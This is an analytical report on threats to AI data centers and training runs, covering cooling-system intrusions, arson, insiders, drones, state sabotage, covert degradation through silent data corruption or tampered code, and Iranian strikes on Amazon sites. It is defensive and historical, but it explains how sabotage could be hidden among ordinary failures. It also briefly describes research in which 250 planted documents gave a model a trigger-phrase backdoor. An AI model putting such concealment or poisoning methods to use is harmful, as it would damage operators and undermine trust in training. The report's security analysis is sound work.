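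This calculation ignores the metal and air around the coolant, which absorb some heat and add a little time. It also assumes that the pumps keep running. If they stop, only the small amount of water in the metal plates on the chips can absorb the heat, and the margin shrinks to seconds. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) offers a fuller model, with separate air and liquid paths and controls that react to temperature. It also points out that detailed measurements of cooling power at AI data centers are rarely public, so outsiders have little data for checking such models.

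An owner can delay overheating with a tank of chilled water. Absorbing 1 MW for ten minutes takes about 14 tonnes of water if the water warms by 10 °C. A 1,000 MW campus would need about 14,000 tonnes for the same period, or nearly six Olympic swimming pools.

### Why the usual result is an outage

Three minutes is very little time for a person to diagnose a fault, but the protection built into the chips works much faster. When a chip's temperature reaches a set limit, the chip throttles, lowering its clock speed and voltage so that it produces less heat. If the temperature keeps rising to a second, higher limit, the hardware cuts the power. These limits are in the chip and the server, so an intruder who controls only the BMS cannot raise them.

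If throttling halves the heat the chips produce, they take twice as long to overheat. But throttling even a few chips slows the whole training run, and a shutdown forces it to restart from its last checkpoint.

The best record of cooling failures at a computing facility comes from Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Chung (2016), in *An Indirect Attack on Computing Infrastructure through Targeted Alteration on Environmental Control*, examined 5,419 incidents between July 2013 and May 2016. Of these, 148 involved cooling, and valve failures accounted for about half of the failures related to environmental control. In the two failure scenarios described, the cabinets overheated and triggered their own emergency power-off. Blue Waters was an older machine with a different cooling system, but modern AI servers also shut down automatically when they overheat.

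An attack can still damage some equipment. When thousands of servers shut down suddenly, a few components usually fail to restart, and a pump or chiller can break if someone forces it to run outside its limits. Destroying a lot of equipment takes detailed knowledge of a particular plant, as it did for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stopping the cooling is much easier, so an outage of hours or days is more likely.

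### The cooling failure that halted CME

An accident in November 2025 showed how long such an outage can last. CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs its markets from a data center in Aurora, Illinois, owned by CyrusOne. The day before Thanksgiving, staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode, according to Carrier Management (2025). They did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers, and the cooling system became overloaded. The first repair attempts made the problem worse, and several chillers failed, according to a CME statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

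CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). More than 16 hours later, CME announced that its markets had halted. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside the building exceeded 38 °C despite freezing weather outside. The outage lasted about ten hours, although the site never lost power. CME decided not to switch to its backup site near New York because the information available to it indicated a brief interruption.

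The site's spare cooling equipment did not prevent the outage. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* explains that extra chillers give limited protection when the fault lies in something they share, such as controls, pipes or operating procedures. An intruder in the BMS could cause this kind of fault and stop the main and spare chillers together. CME's decision to wait suggests that an attacker could also use false temperature readings to persuade operators that a problem was almost over.

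The racks at a new AI campus would produce far more heat per kilogram of coolant than Aurora's, so operators would have minutes rather than hours to respond to a cooling failure. A new campus would also have more automation. Carrier Management reports that the Aurora site was about two decades old and lacked automatic controls that might have corrected the workers' mistake. Such controls make accidents less likely, but they also put more of the plant within an intruder's reach. The delay itself would be modest for a training run, since ten hours is about 0.4 percent of a hundred days.

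The link between power and cooling can also turn a small fault into a large one. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) describes a layout in which the UPS feeds both the server racks and the cooling devices. In an accident at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a component in one UPS blew and all the chillers and water pumps stopped. The data center overheated, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. There were three sets of equipment, so engineers could not immediately explain why everything had stopped.

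### Attacks that look like accidents or ordinary work

Chung was interested in the Blue Waters failures because an attacker could imitate them. The supercomputer was well protected and had gone four years without a successful cyberattack, but it depended on building controls with weaker security. False readings could make those controls adjust the cooling the wrong way until the cabinets shut down, and the staff might blame a faulty valve. In *Availability Attacks on Computing Systems through Alteration of Environmental Control*, Chung, Kalbarczyk and Iyer later designed malware that learns from the plant's own data how to cause such failures and makes them look like accidents. They tested it in simulation.

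This makes the lack of confirmed attacks less reassuring, since an attack of this kind could have been recorded as an equipment failure. Kalbarczyk said some years ago, in ECE Illinois' *Kalbarczyk and Iyer work to improve computer and overall system security*, that no such attack had yet happened, though it isn't clear how anyone would have known if one had. But an attacker can probably pass off an attack as an equipment failure only once or twice at the same site, because an owner whose training cluster goes down a third time from a stuck valve will start looking for another cause.

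Other researchers have studied customers who overheat a data center without breaking into its controls. *Reduced Cooling Redundancy*, by Gao, Xu and colleagues, looks at data centers that save money by running warm. An attacker who runs heavy workloads there can overheat servers, create hot spots around them, raise cooling costs and even cause the cooling to fail. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021) cites a finding that an attack on 2 percent of the servers can seriously affect temperatures throughout the building. *Heat Behind the Meter* examines a similar threat in small shared data centers, where one tenant can overload cooling that others rely on.

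These attacks exploit oversubscription, the practice of installing more equipment than the power or cooling system could support if it all ran at full power. They probably matter less for frontier training, because a company that trains its own models on its own campus has no hostile tenants and must already design for thousands of chips running at full power together. An AI data center that rents out part of its capacity is more exposed.

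### How an attack unfolds, and where defenders can stop it

The attack on heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv is the closest real case. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) reconstruct it in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, a report from the security company Dragos, using details that Ukraine's security service shared. Intruders may have entered a municipal heating company's network in April 2023 through a flaw in an internet-facing router. They stole user credentials in November and December. On the night of January 22, 2024, they sent Modbus commands directly to the heating controllers.

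The attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that the operators could not monitor. The controllers reported false measurements, the system ran incorrectly, and customers lost heat in sub-zero weather. Repairs took almost two days. Graham and colleagues say the company supplied over 600 apartment buildings, but the security service told The Record that "more than 600 households" lost heat and hot water, which would be far fewer people. Dragos believes the attackers used FrostyGoop, malware that sends Modbus commands and that antivirus products did not detect at the time. The attackers did not try to destroy the controllers.

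An attack on a data center's cooling would go through much the same stages, and defenders have a chance to stop it at each one:

| Stage | What happened in Lviv | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a connected machine | Intruders may have used a flaw in a router | Prompt updates; strict login checks for staff and vendors |
| Reaching the controls | The router, servers and controllers were on a poorly divided network | Separate networks with few crossing points |
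| Studying the plant | Intruders had about nine months | Monitoring for unfamiliar connections and commands |
| Changing commands or readings | Controllers accepted commands from the attackers' machines | Protocols that check the sender; hardwired limits |
| Prolonging the effect | Operators could not see the controllers | Independent gauges; manual operation; clean copies of firmware |

Keeping intruders out entirely is difficult. In a 2025 Uptime Institute survey, a third of data center operators named phishing as the main cause of their most damaging cyberattack. Separating the networks is probably the most valuable defense, because an intruder who reaches an old controller faces no further check. Claroty recommends putting the building management system on its own isolated network. Vendors can then connect through a single gateway, which staff open for each job and close afterwards. Some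 sites also use one-way links, which let temperature readings out but physically cannot carry commands in.

Separation makes it harder to collect the remote data that owners want for saving energy and predicting breakdowns. It also depends on the equipment that divides the network. After TLStorm, Armis found five related flaws in Aruba and Avaya network switches that could have let an attacker cross from one part of a network to another.

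Hardwired limits work even when an intruder has full control of the software. A temperature switch wired directly to a breaker can cut power to the racks at a fixed temperature, whatever the BMS screen shows. This protects the chips but guarantees an outage. A switch that starts a spare pump when the flow drops is better for the training run, if the pump can run without instructions from the BMS. Many sites could have both, with the pump switch set to act first.

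Pumps and valves usually have local switches that let staff bypass the software, much as Ukrainian crews closed breakers by hand after the 2015 grid attack. With a margin of three minutes, staff are unlikely to prevent the shutdown, but they can shorten it. They need practice, because improvised repairs can make things worse, as they did at Aurora. Engineers also have to check every controller for altered firmware before reconnecting it. That could take longer on a campus with thousands of controllers than it did in Lviv, unless the owner has kept clean copies of the firmware and settings offline.

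## Arson, insiders and small drones outside open war

Sabotaging a cooling plant through its software takes skill and time, and the intruders in Lviv had about nine months. Setting fire to equipment outside a data center takes much less of both. A small group or one angry employee could try it, and a foreign intelligence service could pay someone to do it. These attackers can carry little and usually get only one attempt, so they can do less than an army.

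### Fire and explosives

An arsonist has to get past a fence or find equipment outside one. Guards, locked doors and fire-suppression systems protect the chips, but much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors. A fire there can disable part of a site's capacity. It would stop the whole site only if the owner had no spare equipment or kept the spares close enough to burn too.

Prosecutors say that on June 21, 2026, a 23-year-old man entered a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center. An explosive device went off as he tried to place it on the equipment. Rossmann (2026), in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*, puts the damage at nearly $148,000. The man suffered burns, called 911 and is due to stand trial in March 2027. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026)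 reports that such substations are largely unstaffed. Neither report mentions an outage at the data center.

Earlier arson campaigns in the United States also did modest damage per attack. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a review from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, counts 239 arsons and bombings by two radical environmental and animal-rights groups between 1995 and 2010. It also cites an FBI estimate of more than 600 criminal acts between 1996 and 2002, with over $43 million in damage. That averages about $72,000 per act, including vandalism. The average includes a few very expensive fires, such as one at the Vail ski resort in 1998 that cost about $12 million. Even a fire of that size would be a small loss for a campus worth tens of billions of dollars, unless it destroyed something the owner couldn't quickly replace.

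Explosives can do more damage than a simple fire, but people who try to buy them often get caught. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who wanted to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia and had tried to get explosives from an undercover agent. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

### Cut fiber

Fiber-optic cables run for long distances outside any guarded site, so a saboteur can cut one without entering the data center. A cut can disconnect the site but doesn't damage anything inside. Large sites normally have several cables on separate routes, and technicians can often splice a broken one within a day. In July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, saboteurs cut long-distance cables in several parts of France overnight. Some customers lost service, but operators rerouted much of the traffic.

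A data center that answers users' requests can't do so while it is disconnected. A training run on a single campus could continue, because the GPUs exchange their results over the campus's own network. Engineers elsewhere couldn't monitor the run, and the site couldn't send checkpoints to a distant backup. A run split between campuses is more vulnerable, since each campus eventually has to wait for results from the others.

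### Employees and contractors

A hostile employee or contractor already has a badge or a password. In April 2007 a contractor at California's grid operator used an emergency power-off button to shut down computers in its data center. Staff needed about seven hours to restore them, and the damage came to about $14,000.

Insiders with access to software have caused longer outages. In 2018, five months after leaving Cisco, an engineer got into the company's cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines that ran its Webex Teams service. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working, some for two weeks. US prosecutors say two brothers who worked for a federal contractor deleted about 96 government databases in February 2025, just after the company fired them. An insider who deleted the checkpoints from an AI training run could similarly destroy weeks of work if the owner kept no copy beyond the insider's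 reach.

Insiders are also easier to identify than strangers. Door and login records usually narrow the suspects to a short list, which should deter anyone who expects to stay in the country but would do much less to deter a foreign agent who plans to leave. Companies can require two people to approve dangerous actions and can cancel workers' access before dismissing them. Those controls are harder to apply during construction, when thousands of workers from many subcontractors pass through a campus and a hidden fault may not appear until much later.

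### Small drones and the protection of distance

A small drone can fly over the fence from a launch site within a few kilometers. It can damage exposed equipment, but it typically carries no more than a few kilograms and can't demolish a large building. Bad weather, radio jamming and the difficulty of obtaining a reliable explosive charge limit what an amateur could do. A well-prepared state service can overcome more of these limits by sending many drones at once.

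On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones near several Russian air bases in an operation called Spiderweb. It had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on trucks and driven them across Russia. One of the bases, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Less than two weeks later, Israel used drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran to attack air defenses and missile launchers there.

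Before these operations, planners could treat distance from the enemy's border as protection against cheap weapons, because only expensive missiles and long-range aircraft could travel that far. Spiderweb showed that an attacker can cover most of the distance by road. This weakens the argument that campuses in Indiana or Inner Mongolia are safe because they are deep inside their own countries.

Distance still makes an attack harder to organize. Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing Spiderweb, needed people and vehicles inside Russia, and failed to carry out the planned strike on one base. Ukraine was also already at war, so it had less reason to fear retaliation than a state attacking an American campus in peacetime. Parked bombers have thin skins and are often full of fuel, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same drones would do against a concrete data hall.

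Most of the drone reports that alarmed Europe in late 2025 involved airports and military bases, and many were only sightings. Copenhagen's airport closed for nearly four hours that September, and Danish police had not publicly identified an operator by the end of the year. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips about mysterious drones in New Jersey in late 2024, of which only about 100 needed further investigation. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. A drone over a data center could be scouting for an attack, but it could also belong to a surveyor, journalist or hobbyist taking photographs.

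### Threats and violence against people

In the United States, the most serious violence connected with data centers in 2026 has been against people. In April, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis councilor's home and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). Police called the shooting isolated. That month, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man over a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of an AI company's chief executive. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports that, according to the indictment, he was carrying a document that advocated violence against AI executives and investors. In May, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned over death threats tied to a 1.4-gigawatt Stargate project, the Miami Herald reports.

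None of this damaged a data center, though threats could delay one by driving out the officials who have to approve it. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) tracked discussion of data centers on social media, mainly X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a tiny share of the opposition to data centers. Most of the direct threats of violence were against infrastructure, and many of the vaguer posts named no site and did not seem credible. A Soufan Center analyst told Heatmap that threats against people were becoming more common.

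Protest is far more common than sabotage. Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026) reports that most of those 37 protesters were peaceful and had broken only petty rules. In July, Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. That incident is harder to classify; the Soufan Center lists it as a sign of escalation but mentions no interruption to the site. American police and intelligence agencies have begun tracking "anti-technology extremists", according to documents obtained by WIRED and described in Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. Counting protesters together with people who plant bombs would make the danger to data centers look much greater than it is.

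### State-linked sabotage in Europe

Europe has a longer recent record of sabotage that governments link to a foreign state. In a dataset published in March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counted three suspected Russian attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Transport and government each made up about 27 percent of the targets, and critical infrastructure and industry each made up about 21 percent. About a third of the attacks used explosives or fire. The numbers are small, and part of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for a Russian connection.

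The people who carry out these attacks are often cheap to hire. Lithuanian prosecutors said that Russian military intelligence was behind a fire at an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024, and that the young arsonists had expected €10,000 and a used BMW.

The attempted arson at a Vilnius data center in October 2026 seems to be part of a similar series. On September 23, a fire at a Starlink ground station near Warsaw destroyed the distribution panel connected to its antennas, according to Meduza's *Starlink ground station catches fire near Warsaw* (2026). On October 9, arsonists destroyed three antennas and damaged five at a station near Sofia. According to The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries* (2026), police in Lithuania believe the same two men then traveled to Vilnius, where SpaceX rents premises from the data center company Delska. The site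 supports nine antennas, which Ukraine uses in part.

A guard quickly put out the fire in Vilnius, and it did not damage the Starlink equipment. Daily Baltic's *Police identify two suspects in attempted Starlink arson in Vilnius* (2026) reports that the company had received a warning about possible threats. A Lithuanian crisis official said that a successful fire would probably have caused some disruption, but that other stations were available, according to Daily Baltic's *Police investigate attempted arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius* (2026). The case is weak evidence of a campaign against AI data centers, but it shows that a data center can attract an attack because of one tenant.

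### The Gladstone assessment

The best-known warning about cheap sabotage comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, and executives of companies that design and build data centers. In November 2024, Harris and Harris also joined a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel on a visit to a data center housing AI clusters.

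One special forces operator judged that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component there. Harris and Harris asked the site's security lead how long recovery would take, and he replied, "A year? Six months at least." From this and a similar estimate, they conclude that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of service for more than six months. They withhold the component's identity and the method, but say that simple, cheap additions to the site could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

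The attack would leave most of the $2 billion investment intact but unusable. If the site had a working life of five years, losing six months would waste about a tenth of its value, or $200 million, which is roughly 10,000 times the $20,000 spent on the attack.

The long waits for large transformers support the claim that repairs would be slow. Harris and Harris add that many critical parts come from China, which could delay shipments during a race to build advanced AI. The rest of the claim depends on expert judgment about one unnamed site, and because of the redactions, outsiders can't check whether the site had spares or could have bypassed the damage. After the Metcalf shooting, the utility finished its repairs in under a month. The Mesa explosion also did far less damage than the Gladstone scenario.

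Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that the report's authors heard of a real attack on one component of another AI data center. The attack would reportedly have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. The site, component and attacker are secret, so readers can check little of the account. The scenario is plausible for a site that depends on a single exposed component and has no replacement, but much less certain for a gigawatt campus, which costs many times more than $2 billion and probably has many units of the same equipment.

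### Telling an accident from an attack

Most data center fires are not sabotage, but investigators may not know at first whether a particular fire was an attack. Data center fires and power failures have doubled since 2024, according to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. The industry has also grown quickly since then, so more accidents would be unsurprising even if each site were as safe as before.

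Even an obvious break-in can be hard to interpret. On the day of the Mesa explosion, police said a suspect had been electrocuted while tampering with a substation (Weiss, 2026, *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*). That description could also have fit a copper thief. Five months later, prosecutors announced an indictment that described an explosive device. The charges include arson and weapons offenses but not terrorism, and the connection to the data center doesn't prove that the data center was the intended target.

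Knowing who started a fire does not establish who ordered it. German police detained the two Vilnius suspects within five days, but a week later investigators had not established the ultimate motive or confirmed a link to Russia. Lithuania's prime minister had already called the attack part of Russia's hybrid warfare. Poland suspected sabotage the day after its Starlink fire and formally blamed Russia about three weeks later, after the arrest of two Turkish citizens, according to ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026). The Polish government took a year to say it was certain that Russian intelligence was responsible for the May 2024 fire that destroyed a Warsaw shopping center with about 1,400 shops.

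Local anger about data centers could give a foreign intelligence service cover. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, says people with anti-technology, anti-government and environmental motives have all made data centers a target, according to Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly*. A foreign service could recruit someone with a real grievance or leave a note expressing a fake one.

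Harris and Harris accept that no site can be impenetrable. They want security good enough to make attacks attributable, so that the United States can credibly threaten retaliation. Cameras and access records can help identify who entered a site, but proving who paid them may require intercepted messages or a confession. A government with such evidence may not want to reveal how it got it.

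## Covert degradation of a training run

Covert sabotage of a training run would slow the run or produce a worse model while leaving the building and equipment standing. The owner might not notice it, whereas an owner whose substation burns down knows at once that something is wrong, even if nobody can prove who did it. An attacker could make chips fail more often, make them calculate wrongly without raising an error, or corrupt the code or data. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists such operations among the ways a state could hold back a rival's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cautions that it is hard to predict how well sabotage would work.

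All three methods imitate faults that also occur without sabotage, so how well an attacker could hide depends on how common those faults are and how closely operators examine each one.

### Ordinary failure rates

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table converts these figures to a common scale, assuming eight GPUs per server for the Meta job. It also includes Meta's older figure for Llama 3, a 2024 model.

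| Cluster | Interruptions per day | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 9 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 GPUs, estimate (Salpekar and colleagues) | 80 | 0.8 |
| Up to 16,384 GPUs, Llama 3 (2024) | 8 | 0.5 |

Normal failure rates differ between clusters by a factor of nearly three, though operators may count failures differently. The operators of a new cluster don't know where in that range its failure rate will fall, so sabotage would probably be easiest to hide in its first weeks of operation.

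Many failures are also hard to explain. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 38,236 failures with a clear error signal over three months and 5,948 without one, mostly jobs that hung.

### Chips that fail more often

An attacker who could tamper with a site's cooling, power or firmware might make the chips unreliable without stopping them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) states that high temperatures and heavy workloads make errors more likely. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), demanding training jobs can also expose defects that factory tests missed.

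The symptoms of sabotage would include memory errors and hung jobs, which are also common without it. GPU memory caused 22.9 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. A routine hardware upgrade can also raise the error rate. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which Nvidia's H100 chips had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100.

Engineers might detect such an attack by mapping where failures occur, even if the number of failures doesn't reveal it. Faults caused by one cooling loop or power feed would cluster in the machines it serves, and engineers could move a suspect server elsewhere to see whether it still fails. Cooling caused only two of nearly 680 interruptions at Meta, so even a handful more would stand out if engineers traced them to cooling.

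An attacker could also slow the machines down without crashing anything, and an hour-long slowdown would look normal. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects GPUs, cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion and says hardware faults can last much longer.

Meta's diagnostic software looks for the GPU that is delaying the others. In tests with about 1,500 injected faults that made jobs hang, it identified the faulty server 97.8 percent of the time. But it would have trouble detecting an attack that slowed every machine equally. Operators would have to compare the cluster's speed with its past record, or run the same work on another cluster, to notice such an attack.

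### Calculations that are silently wrong

Sometimes a chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The GPUs in a training run combine their results at every step, so one faulty machine can corrupt the update that all of them apply.

In its *Gemini* (2023) report, Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. In Meta's more recent 32,000-GPU job, silent corruption and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 parameters out of two trillion jumped to enormous values.

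The best evidence on how these errors affect a model comes from machines that were actually defective. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on healthy servers and on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. During training from scratch, the loss curve (the model's prediction error over time) looked almost the same on both groups of servers, even as the models' parameters drifted apart. At worst, the errors distorted a single training step's update to the model by 5.1 percent.

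The researchers also gave an existing model extra training on six question-answering tasks. Most of the models from defective servers did about as well as the healthy one, and their answers differed no more than if they had been trained on the same data in a different order. But one server produced a burst of errors near the end of a task, and that model scored zero. Random errors therefore seem an unreliable way to make a model worse, because most of them have little lasting effect on training.

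A saboteur would not have to choose errors at random. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into different parts of small language models and found that some conspicuous errors faded while some barely visible ones did lasting damage. This makes the loss curve a weak check on its own. Operators have better ones:

- Repeated calculations: the software runs a suspicious step again and compares the results.
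- Known-answer tests: a server performs a short training run whose correct result the operator already has.
- Comparison across machines: a spare group of GPUs repeats another group's work, or the software looks for a machine whose numbers differ from the rest.

According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report, the system repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because something looked wrong, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. The system usually identified a faulty chip within a few minutes, which could take many hours on earlier runs. The checks designed by Xia and colleagues added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time.

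### Corrupted code and data

Repeating a training step on another machine exposes a faulty chip but not tampered software. If someone has altered the training code, every healthy machine will run it and get the same wrong answer.

Engineers change training code constantly, which makes sabotage harder to recognize. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts at ByteDance in three months to adjust code or data. In one month, the company's larger jobs had 62 crashes from illegal memory access, of which 41 came from its own code and 21 from the infrastructure. An engineer who finds a harmful line of code may therefore reasonably assume that a colleague made a mistake.

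In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training for a research project. It denied online claims that the damage involved 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, but later sued the former intern for about $1.1 million.

Engineers can check for altered code by returning to an earlier version and repeating part of the run. ByteDance's engineers sometimes do this after an upgrade, going back several steps to confirm that the new loss curve matches the old one exactly. Digital fingerprints of the approved code and data reveal later changes, and a second reviewer may catch a harmful change before approval.

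Corrupted data is harder to find because a training set is too large for people to read. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic and two British institutes showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The models otherwise behaved normally. Making a model worse at everything would probably take much more bad text, which filters and spot checks are more likely to catch. Developers also train small models first to predict how the large one should improve. They would investigate if it fell short, though an honest design error could also cause a shortfall.

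### Stuxnet at Natanz

The United States and Israel developed Stuxnet to slow Iran's nuclear program without bombing it. The malware infected controllers at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges linked in cascades of 164.

An early version of Stuxnet, active by late 2007, closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute did not know why the attackers chose only a third of the cascades, but thought this could break many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. A later version briefly sped the centrifuges up or slowed them down, with about a month between attacks, and disabled the alarms. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that the control room meanwhile displayed readings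 recorded weeks earlier, and that managers blamed human error.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspection reports to estimate the damage from Stuxnet. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10 percent normally broke each year, so the loss was roughly a year's ordinary breakage in a much shorter time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters, so a saboteur would have even more ordinary breakdowns to hide among there than at Natanz.

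Estimates of the time gained vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. A February 2011 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted by the Iran Times, concluded more cautiously that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 but not the buildup of low-enriched uranium. It also noted that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, which would make each loss more serious.

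*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence that Stuxnet did damage circumstantial and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

The dispute persists because nobody knows how much uranium Iran would have enriched without Stuxnet. Production rose while the plant was losing centrifuges, but it stayed far below the centrifuges' designed output. The attack may therefore have achieved little, or it may have prevented faster growth. Inspectors could count the missing machines but couldn't establish why each had broken, and badly made parts could explain some of the losses.

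### Comparing a training run with a centrifuge hall

A degraded training run is much easier to investigate than a centrifuge that has broken apart, which cannot be run again to find out what went wrong. Training software logs each step and saves checkpoints, and engineers can repeat part of the run on other machines. They can often undo the damage too, by removing the cause and resuming from a checkpoint saved before the damage began.

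These advantages depend on the checks being independent of whatever the attacker controls, as a closer precedent than Stuxnet shows. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that introduced small errors into engineering calculations. Symantec researchers then found that it falsified simulations of nuclear detonations so that workable designs appeared to fail, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Albright, who thinks the target was Iran, says engineers would probably not have found a change of 1 to 5 percent unusual.

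SentinelLABS notes that repeating the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the errors. But the malware also spread to other computers on the same network, so a second machine could give the same wrong answer. Comparing servers in a training cluster could likewise fail if an attacker had altered the software on all of them. The owner would need to check the results against a reference machine with its own trusted copy of the software.

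Repeating a run exactly also takes some preparation, because large runs often use fast methods that give slightly different results each time. Meta's engineers had to switch some of these off for their test runs on single servers. If they are left on, small deliberate errors can be hard to tell apart from harmless rounding differences.

### Secrecy against effect

Suppose sabotage reduces a cluster's useful work by a fraction f. The run then takes 1 / (1 − f) times as long. A hundred-day run would take about 102 days if f is 2 percent and 125 days if f is 20 percent.

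A 2 percent loss of training time could easily pass unnoticed, since Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent between 95 and 97 percent of its time training. A 20 percent loss would stand out on an established cluster, and a company paying for tens of thousands of idle chips would look hard for the cause. An attacker could therefore delay a run by a couple of days with little risk of discovery, but would probably be caught before the run ended if they tried to delay it by several weeks.

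The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations generally face this kind of trade-off. In Aanonsen's summary of his view, improving speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two, and secrecy conflicts with all three. The cyber conflict scholar Jason Healey replies that repeated operations can add up and that states may accept more risk when the stakes are higher. A state could degrade several of a rival's runs by 2 percent each, but if the runs took place at the same time, the rival would still lose only about two days.

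Corruption that the owner discovers late could waste much more work. If an attacker began corrupting a run on day 20 and the owner found out on day 60, the owner might have to discard 40 days of work, or all 60 if nobody could tell when the corruption began. The attacker would have to evade every check for those 40 days and still do enough damage to make the work worthless.

Discovering sabotage can also slow the victim's later work. After Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their own computers and equipment, according to Zero Day. An AI company that found one saboteur might likewise stop to inspect its other clusters and run more checks on every later model. At the overhead Xia and colleagues measured, their checks alone would add about two to seven days to a hundred-day run.

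## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone struck close to a third in Bahrain. The Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's armed forces that controls most of the country's missiles and drones, claimed responsibility. In mid-November Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, still listed a major outage in both countries. By then it had given up on recovering some of its customers' data.

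### The strikes and Iran's reasons

The war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. The Emirati military counted two cruise missiles, 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones in the opening attacks on the UAE, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

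AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, so one zone's failure should not stop the others. The UAE and Bahrain regions have three zones each. AWS labels the UAE zones mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3.

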